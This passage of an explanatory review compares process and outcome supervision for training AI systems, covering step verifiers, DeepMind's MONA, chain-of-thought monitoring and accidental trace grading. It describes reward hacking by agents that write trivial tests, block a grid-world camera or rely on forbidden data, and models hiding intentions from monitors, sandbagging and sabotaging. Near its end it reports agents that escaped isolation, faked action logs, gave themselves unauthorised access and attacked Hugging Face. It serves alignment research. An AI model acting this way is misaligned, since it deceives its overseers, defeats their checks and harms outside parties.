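The improvement helped less with choosing among proofs. When the verifier picked one of 16 attempts at each IMO-level problem, human graders had marked 35.9% of its picks fully correct, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The researchers have not yet trained a proof-writing policy against the verifier, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown.

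Lean can also reject the code for a step when the sentence describing that step is correct. In one discarded proof, the model correctly stated that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but cited the fact in a form that its version of Lean's library didn't accept. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to audit flagged steps without seeing the labels. It judged that most steps with this kind of coding failure were sound, so the researchers removed such proofs. Even in the two largest categories they kept, it judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Labels of "correct" were much more reliable, and the audit disputed only one of 52 proofs with that label.

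### Other work with checkable steps

Proofs are unusually well suited to process supervision. A reader can judge each step from the text and established mathematics, and if every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. Few other kinds of work have both properties, but some come close because a professional guideline prescribes the steps.

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) tested one such case, the rating of bias risk in clinical trials. Reviewers cannot observe a trial's bias directly, so they answer a fixed series of questions, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments, and a decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. Correct answers guarantee the rating the guideline calls for, but wrong answers can also lead to it, so checking each answer adds information that the final rating does not give.

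The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The outcome reward compared the model's rating with the one in a published medical review, and the process reward compared the model's answers to the guideline's questions with reference answers. The table shows accuracy on 1,846 ratings.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.9% |
| Final rating | 81.5% |
| Final rating and steps checked by rule | 87.9% |
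| Final rating and steps judged by a general language model | 78.2% |
| Final rating and steps judged by a medical PRM | 76.8% |
| Steps checked by rule, without the final rating | 40.2% |

Checking steps with rules added 6.4 points here, and about 2 and 4 points on two other test sets. Having a model judge the steps lowered accuracy, although the paper describes this as an improvement over outcome-only training. The 40.2% does not fairly represent process supervision alone, because full process supervision would also grade the last step, the rating. The rule-based checks also depend on a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the reference answers.

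Such checks need reasoning that a program can read. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model to write structured traces, so that a program can extract individual claims and compare them with known facts. Those facts are harder to supply for open-ended medical reasoning. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that judges may approve wrong steps if they rely on what they learned in training, so its method has the judge retrieve clinical evidence instead.

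A process reward model (PRM) trained on formal reasoning can also help a little with informal tasks. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on 40,000 steps of formal logic and proofs labelled by automatic checkers. They used the PRMs to choose among seven answers to everyday reasoning problems, such as working out when someone was free to visit an art show. On three such tasks, average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.0% with a PRM built on Llama, but only from 69.7% to 70.7% with one built on Qwen. Formal training can also make a PRM too strict. One of them marked down a harmless rounding of 5.444… to 5.44.

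Proofs suit process-based supervision because valid steps guarantee a correct result. Long-range forecasts and policy advice, the tasks without observable outcomes that concerned Ought, lack that guarantee. An overseer can check whether an adviser read the evidence correctly and considered the main objections, but a carefully reasoned forecast can still be wrong. Rewarding sound steps in these fields therefore depends on the overseer's judgement of good reasoning, and there is no equivalent of Lean to confirm that judgement.

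## Google DeepMind's MONA: rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement alone

Google DeepMind designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to train agents on an overseer's judgement of each step, without rewarding them for the step's results. The training is "myopic" because it credits each step only with its own reward. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer, a person or a model, considers how useful the step is likely to be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested MONA in three small environments where ordinary reinforcement learning taught agents to cheat. The MONA agents didn't learn to cheat, and in a programming task they wrote better code.

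### Why a reward for every step isn't enough

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. For example, an agent might weaken a check and exploit the weakness later. Such strategies are harder to catch because early steps can make later evaluations unreliable or lead to situations no human has seen before.

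Grading every step doesn't prevent this by itself. In a situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Even if a careful overseer supplies every $r$, the agent therefore learns to take steps that look good and also lead to high scores later, some of which may be undeserved.

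MONA drops the sum and maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can put a great deal of work into $r^A$, even a whole research project, but must not base it on what actually happened after the action. An outcome can still count for the step that directly produces it. If an agent writes a program and a computer runs it, the result can be part of $r^I$ for writing the program, but earlier steps get no credit for it. The one-step episodes that Uesato and colleagues used are close to this, since the scores came from a PRM trained on human judgements.

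Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to show how an agent's incentives differ between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later situation and reward, whereas in MONA they end with the action's immediate effect, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore gets no extra reward for preparing a later hack unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

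MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, because the agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues consider that problem easier if developers keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately. The proof also covers only what training rewards. It does not rule out a model that acquired long-term aims in some other way, or a hack whose steps each happen to look good in advance.

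### Easy tests make bad code look good

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the difficult cases. The program's reward is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The set-up imitates projects in which a developer depends on an agent to help define what counts as success.

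The agent can get more reward by writing tests that almost any program would pass. Suppose its program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set. The reward for writing tests has a tenth the weight of the reward for passing them. Ignoring discounting and the length penalty, the credit for writing the tests is as follows.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing valid tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
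| Reward for passing them | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were hacking the reward. For a problem that asked for a function to sort a list, one of these agents wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Returning the list unchanged even scored slightly higher on length, because the program was eight characters shorter and each character lost 0.002 points. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on programs that returned a constant.

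The MONA agents earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests not used in training. By the developer's real standard, the alignment tax was therefore negative. Under MONA, the agents had nothing to gain from writing easy tests, but the result doesn't mean that MONA taught them to write thorough ones, since the grader ignored coverage under both methods.

The experiment favours MONA in some ways. The researchers built the environment so that a multi-step hack would earn reward, and the hack was simple enough for a small model to find. They also told the model it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because Gemini was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved little. They believe this prompt affected learning in subtle ways. A developer whose tests came from a reliable outside source would have much less to gain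 from MONA.

Both methods still allowed one kind of single-step cheating, in which a program recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this. If each special case took 50 characters, ten of them would reduce the reward by a full point, as much as the program could gain by passing every test.

### How far ahead an agent can safely look

The language-model experiments had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid world, Camera Dropbox, to study longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four board pushes boxes into a hole, earning 1 point for each box and losing 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in both. The intended solution earns 0.90 if it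 takes 10 moves, while the hack earns 1.80 if it takes 20.

To generate the approval, the researchers first computed a policy that solved the task as intended, then rated each action by how valuable the resulting position was under that policy. They varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that training takes into account. MONA has a horizon of one step.

With accurate approval, the MONA agent learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Random noise in the approval made the MONA agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without reward hacking. A developer with a mediocre overseer might therefore train the agent to optimise over a few steps, at some risk of hacking.

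How far ahead training can safely look depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, training could look further ahead before hacking appeared. A developer usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take, so they can use this only to make a cautious guess at a safe horizon. A shorter horizon also isn't always safer or less rewarding. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

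They also tried removing the approval altogether. Without it, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. The agent thus gets most of its safety from the short horizon and most of its competence from the approval. Poor approval can both weaken the agent and mislead it.

The same contrast appeared when the researchers replaced the exact calculations with a neural network trained by PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. MONA also corrected a network that started out hacking every time. Since that network already knew the hack, MONA must have changed what training rewarded, not just kept the agent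 from discovering the hack.

MONA's results here are excellent, but the approval came from a policy that had already solved the task properly. The grid world tests what happens when good approval is available, so it can't show how much such approval would cost for a task the developer doesn't know how to solve.

### When the honest score is lower

The third environment is designed so that ignoring a forbidden piece of information, the applicant's nationality, lowers accuracy. An agent summarises a fictional loan application and then decides whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. Nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow, which the agent may use, predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the best possible average is 1 with nationality and 0.4 without it.

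Over five training runs, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible using only the permitted information, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the agent did much worse, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The agent trained with MONA came close to the best score possible with the permitted information, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

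The MONA agent is about 30 percentage points less accurate than the other agent. Any method that obeyed the rule would have the same loss, because the other agent's extra accuracy comes entirely from breaking it. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would rank the MONA agent far below the other one.

### Approval from rollouts brings the hacking back

Judging every step takes a lot of work, and rollouts seem to offer a way to look ahead with less. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by having a frozen model finish the task from the agent's summary. They used the reward for the frozen model's decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic because the agent's own later decision no longer affected the credit for the summary.

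Multi-step reward hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, and it received approval for doing so. Removing the link between an agent's present and future actions is therefore not enough to prevent this. The approval must also depend on whether the step seems good to the overseer, not on the result it produces.

MONA therefore doesn't offer the labour savings of Math-Shepherd and related methods. A model can still judge steps without seeing their results, as the language model did when it checked the tests in the coding experiment. The developer then has to pay to run the model on each step and trust its judgement.

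Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. The table lists them from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how he would finish the task himself after this step | Only steps that the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing its later actions | Steps whose value the overseer can recognise |
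| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't point out |
| Finishes the task himself in a simulator and looks at the result | Hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | The same hacks as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

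They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first because an overseer can often recognise a good step without being able to complete the plan. The prediction market carries a more surprising risk, which is that a more accurate forecast of the score can make the approval less safe. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning that the agent is breaking the rule.

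Heath began to test learned approval in the grid world. One simple classifier predicts whether an action is part of intended behaviour, another predicts whether it is part of a hack, and the approval is the difference between the two predictions. The best run with calibrated classifiers showed no reward hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval.

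These figures are weak evidence about the tax. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations used a single random seed. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might improve performance or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also need examples of hacks that someone has already recognised, while MONA's main attraction is that it should work when overseers can't recognise hacks.

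### Good strategies that nobody foresees

The main objection to MONA is that it also discards good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In Go, discarding such moves would have no benefit, because the designers want exactly what the reward measures, which is winning. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer can't tell which.

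A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer, because judging a move is often easier than finding it. Suppose an overseer playing a game chooses move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, and goes on to win 50% of games after A and 70% after B. A perfect imitator would win 54% of games. If the overseer could correctly rate each move by his own chance of winning after it, a MONA agent would always choose B and win at least 70%.

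Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general. Let $\pi$ be an expert's policy, and let the approval for an action be the expected future reward if the expert takes over afterwards. The MONA agent then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ and then following the expert. Choosing the best action at every step by this measure can never do worse than the expert. If the approval reflects an optimal policy instead, MONA is optimal too.

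The proof is less reassuring when the overseer doesn't know the true values. Rollouts of the expert would estimate the quantity in the theorem, but in the loan experiment, approval based on rollouts allowed hacking to return. If the overseer predicts the values instead, he won't reward hacks he can't foresee, but he also won't reward unexpectedly good moves. The theorem also concerns measured reward, so it guarantees a better score than imitation but not necessarily a better result.

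An agent could narrow the gap by explaining its proposals, because an overseer who would never have thought of a strategy may still approve of it after hearing the reasons. This could let MONA agents go well beyond their overseers' abilities, but it also gives them more opportunity to win approval with a misleading explanation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk as a form of single-step reward hacking, which they would leave to other methods of improving oversight.

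### Approving one action in a long project

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier proposed training AI systems to write plans that look good to people, with rewards that rarely or never depend on how well the plans work. To earn an undeserved reward, a system would have to mislead the reader of its plan, and a developer can protect that one judgement more easily than everything that affects a real-world result. Karnofsky treats such systems as deliberately limited. They might be less useful than the most capable AI but still good enough to improve cybersecurity, help with alignment research or check other systems' work.

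Developers could apply the idea to an agent through audits. The agent thinks in isolation and proposes an action, and an auditor judges a small sample of proposals before anyone carries them out. Each judgement trains only the thinking since the previous action. The agent could think for hours in a form nobody can read, because the auditor grades only the proposal. Auditing a sample would also take much less work than reading every step of a reasoning trace.

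Sceptics expect this approach to have small drawbacks with current AI but large ones with systems that have to work things out over long projects. Suppose an agent has spent weeks tracing a fault in a large program and proposes to rerun one test on an older computer. The idea may be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the investigation will struggle to tell it from many others that sound equally reasonable. The auditor's ratings have to favour useful proposals over merely plausible ones, because training gives the agent no other reason to care whether the project succeeds. In the worst case, the auditor would have to repeat much of the investigation.

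The auditor also has difficulty judging how an agent gathers information, because the best experiment depends on what the agent doesn't yet know, which the auditor can't observe directly. An agent may claim to be uncertain because asking for more evidence sounds careful, or leave out a useful experiment because its reasons would sound odd. The auditor then favours experiments that would help the auditor, which may not be the ones that would help the agent.

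Good records and AI assistance would make these audits easier. Ordinary mistakes in approval also needn't ruin a project, because an overseer who approves a wrong step can notice the lack of progress and approve going back. Larger steps would require fewer judgements and give the agent more room to solve problems by itself, but they would also leave more room for a harmful action within a single step.

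No experiment has measured how much performance MONA sacrifices on projects lasting days or weeks. The closest evidence from a language-model agent comes from Wei and colleagues, whose agent was less accurate when they credited its search turns separately, but they didn't try to develop approval that would make separate credit work well.

MONA also doesn't make an agent completely safe. A capable agent may develop aims about the future because such aims usually help it produce proposals that overseers like. If it later finds an opportunity unlike anything in training, those aims could lead it to act against its overseers, and it might then be too late to correct it. MONA avoids rewarding multi-step hacks during training, but a developer would still need other protection against goals that generalise badly.

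### When the cost might be worth paying

Changing the training code is fairly simple. The trainer divides each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and runs the usual algorithm. Most of the engineering effort goes into deciding how large a step should be and producing approval good enough to replace feedback from results. If developers wait until multi-step hacking becomes a serious problem, their first attempts at approval may produce weak agents.

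Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm, so MONA wasn't worth the likely loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first. This advice depends on how well developers can see what their agents are doing, and it becomes weaker as agents work for longer and in less familiar settings.

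Monitoring can also fail if developers train against it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious emails. If a scanner penalises the malicious code, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to disguise the code, because that avoids the penalty and keeps the profit. Under MONA, disguising the code earns no extra approval unless the overseer sees some benefit in it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that MONA may be worth its drawbacks even for less advanced systems when a developer can't tolerate occasional hidden failures of a safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all.

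## Rewarding answers while leaving the reasoning ungraded

After DeepSeek-R1 and similar models succeeded with rewards for correct answers, many safety researchers backed a plan in which the developer rewards only the answer, and people or other models read the reasoning trace for signs of trouble. This reverses OpenAI's 2023 advice, which was to reward reasoning that people endorse. Under the newer plan, the trace is useful evidence because nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

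OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning trace as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a monitor read the traces and actions of an agent that was learning to make software pass its tests. The monitor was very successful at catching attempts to subvert the tests, including two large spikes during training, when the agent discovered reward hacks that worked in nearly all its environments.

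### How grading can spoil the evidence

Suppose a programming agent can pass a difficult set of tests 20% of the time by working honestly, or every time by tampering with the tests. If it tampers, it can write the plan in its reasoning trace or leave it out. The answer reward is 1 if the tests pass, and the trace reward is 1 if a grader finds nothing wrong in the reasoning.

| What the agent does | Answer reward only | Trace reward only | Both |
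|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Tampers and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampers and leaves out the plan | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If only the answer is rewarded, tampering increases the model's reward but hiding it adds nothing, so a monitor has a good chance of finding the plan in the trace. If only the trace is rewarded, tampering adds nothing. Hidden tampering becomes the best choice only when both are rewarded. The developer would then see fewer suspicious traces and might conclude that the problem was solved. Experiments have shown that grading a trace can make it less informative without stopping the misbehaviour.

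The example assumes that the agent can tamper without writing down the plan. A complicated plan may need written reasoning, which would make the plan harder to hide.

Answer rewards don't guarantee a useful trace either. A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and legible if a person can follow it. Answer rewards favour faithfulness because they encourage a model to use what it writes, but they don't reward legibility. *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) makes this objection to OpenAI's first reasoning model. Training for better answers can improve the reasoning expressed in the words, but it can also favour subtle forms of self-prompting and, in principle, a private language. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was a mild loss of legibility.

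Readers of that essay disagreed about how far this would go. One pointed out that models rely on their original understanding of language to choose their next steps, which makes it hard for them to abandon ordinary language. Another expected developers to move from readable traces to specialised jargon and then to reasoning without words, because each change would make models more capable, but less safe.

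### What safety researchers had agreed on

In 2025, researchers from several organisations argued in a position paper that developers should try to keep traces useful for monitoring. They acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. Because traces might stop being informative, they asked developers to consider how training decisions affect the traces. The paper didn't commit any company to leaving traces ungraded.

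One supporter thought its main value was making the danger widely known, and expected companies to face strong pressure to grade traces. If a company penalised bad thoughts during training, its models would probably behave better after release, at least at first. The company could then report an improvement while losing its best warning of more serious problems.

The online discussion beneath the paper turned to whether safety researchers had abandoned an earlier agreement. One participant recalled a consensus in favour of process supervision and quoted publications from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic had written that process-oriented learning might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. The participant gave three reasons for the change:

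- Outcome rewards seemed to work better.
- They had not yet made reasoning opaque.
- The reward hacking they caused was still fairly easy to see in the traces.

A researcher who had worked on MONA rejected this history and said that many people at OpenAI had explicitly preferred outcome rewards for safety reasons, because they wanted to avoid putting pressure on the reasoning trace. At Google DeepMind, the researcher said, perhaps five to ten people out of thousands had favoured process supervision on safety grounds. Another participant also remembered only a minority trying to maintain that position, which had attracted less agreement than the new paper.

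The publications show that process supervision had prominent support, but they don't show that most researchers had agreed to avoid outcome rewards. The two sides also had different tasks in mind. The MONA researcher had never objected to outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers, and cared much more about long tasks with vague goals. R1's success in mathematics doesn't show which method is better for those long tasks.

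The participant who recalled a consensus argued that if developers had dropped one safety preference when it became inconvenient, they would probably also start grading traces once that brought a substantial benefit. Another participant replied that a norm can be worth defending even if developers eventually abandon it, because the delay may be useful.

### The case against mixing the rewards

Some researchers think that combining process and outcome rewards is worse for safety than using either alone. Outcome rewards encourage a model to find new strategies, including ones its developers would reject, and process rewards then encourage it to describe those strategies in acceptable terms. For this reason, one participant in the 2025 discussion wanted researchers to explore the two kinds of reward separately, but also expected process supervision to be uncompetitive.

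Mixing answer checks with PRM scores is often the best way to raise accuracy, so avoiding it because of this objection would mean giving up some accuracy. Cheng and colleagues got their best averages by adding some answer checks to PRM scores, and *VeriGate* also used both. However, those experiments didn't test whether the policies learned to make bad reasoning look convincing.

Defenders of grading both answers and reasoning traces reply that the danger depends on what the trace grader rewards or penalises. Penalising a model for admitting to a reward hack while rewarding it for completing the task directly favours concealment, whereas rewarding ordinary language creates much less incentive for it. Developers could also reward legibility in a separate phase, without a competing answer reward, or lightly rewrite hard-to-read traces before training on them.

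The reply is fairly convincing for legibility but weaker for judgements about whether a model's intentions are good, because a misbehaving model would gain by hiding its intentions. Separate phases don't remove this risk completely, since a habit learned in one phase may persist in the next.

Some kinds of process supervision can also leave the trace ungraded. If developers train an agent by auditing its proposed actions, as in the MONA section, its reasoning stays ungraded and can still be monitored.

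### Deliberative alignment: examples first, rewards later

To make its early reasoning models follow safety rules, OpenAI used a method that its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes as a combination of process and outcome supervision. The model is first trained to imitate example reasoning traces, then rewarded for outcomes.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave the model prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and the model wrote reasoning traces that referred to those rules, followed by answers. A reward model with access to the rules filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and finetuned the model on the remaining traces and answers, so the model learned to recall the rules and reason about them. Finally, the same reward model provided the safety reward during reinforcement learning.

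In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how to take payments for a pornographic website in a way the police can't trace to him. The o1 model decodes the request, concludes in its trace that the user is trying to get around the rules, and refuses.

The method needed no human-written traces or answers, so it avoided the main labelling cost of process supervision. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o on safety tests, both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But the models differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from supervising the traces.

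Finetuning on fixed examples affects the trace differently than a reward does, because the model copies the examples instead of trying different wordings and keeping the ones a grader scores highly. But the examples may still teach the model that a trace should look respectable, which could make it less likely to write down a bad intention later.

### What developers disclosed about rewards and traces

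Leaving traces ungraded is harder than it sounds, because large training runs use many graders, and any of them may receive the trace by mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed such cases. The safety organisation Redwood Research collected Anthropic's disclosures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and reviewed OpenAI's in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The table also includes a statement from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025).

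| Model | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Training exposed traces to graders, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic had continued its practice of not training on traces |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An error exposed traces in a very small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Another error exposed traces in about 8% of training episodes |
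| GPT-5.4 Thinking | A grader that could see traces scored 1.5% of the solutions in the affected part of training |

A company's policy is therefore weak evidence that its traces are really ungraded. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work, and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. One check is to change the trace, leave the rest of the episode alone and see whether the reward changes. Inspecting a random sample would also catch large errors. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that 100 samples include at least one is

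$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

OpenAI used an automated system to find its own errors, then checked whether they had caused harm. Showing graders the trace had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a measure of how well monitors could use the traces stayed about the same. OpenAI also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

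Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence and wrote that it removed about 80% of the concern raised by the original news. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the solutions scored by the faulty grader, and the grader penalised only those, the penalties would affect 15 in every million solutions overall. That is too few to move the average, but in a very large training run the penalties might still teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

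Reasoning traces can also change when no grader sees them. Training a model to write acceptable answers may make its reasoning more guarded too, and models trained on the outputs of older models may copy their habits. Redwood warns developers against focusing so much on accidental trace grading that they neglect these other causes.

Reasoning traces had become less useful for monitoring by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its trace, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

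OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't give a cause for the decline or mention whether any rewards depended on the trace, so it's unclear whether trace grading, outcome rewards or greater ability was responsible. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would explain this, but less revealing traces might also have contributed if the monitors relied on them.

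### Agents that tried to find out how they were scored

The clearest recent evidence that outcome rewards reduce safety comes from agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026. The test used ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

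The independent evaluator METR studied about 1,300 transcripts with help from a Redwood researcher. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had impossible tasks, but within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't rely on those flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the scorer would have accepted the calculated flags.

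The agents put a lot of effort into faking the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that agents had successfully faked, though the fakes METR found were only small tests. Yet the agents seemed to make little effort to disguise their reasoning, and often openly described their plans to deceive the scorer. METR suggests they may have learned not to guard against scorers reading their traces, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. That explanation would support leaving traces ungraded, but METR also thinks the agents might have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge.

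The agents' reasoning was open to read, but nobody read it in time to prevent the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its current trace monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Reading traces is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI has since added monitoring to all use of Astra with tools outside the company, at what it calls a significant compute cost. Comparisons that treat outcome supervision as the cheap option should include these costs.

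A trace can also mislead an investigator without any sign of deliberate disguise. During a separate security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic said the behaviour in such incidents included a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

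OpenAI's review of its training runs gives some reason to blame outcome rewards for the July attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the environment that held the library, copied the code and earned a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no function for this. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of unauthorised probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack.

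But the incident doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's report names several other contributors. The 198 ExploitGym tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when they had more time to work. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and agents on the board received requests and assignments from their peers.

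Neither investigation included a similar model trained with process rewards. Such a model might also try to learn how it was scored, since Cheng and colleagues' policies exploited their step grader without any outcome reward. To find out whether MONA would have helped, researchers would need to train the same model with and without it and give both versions the same impossible tasks.
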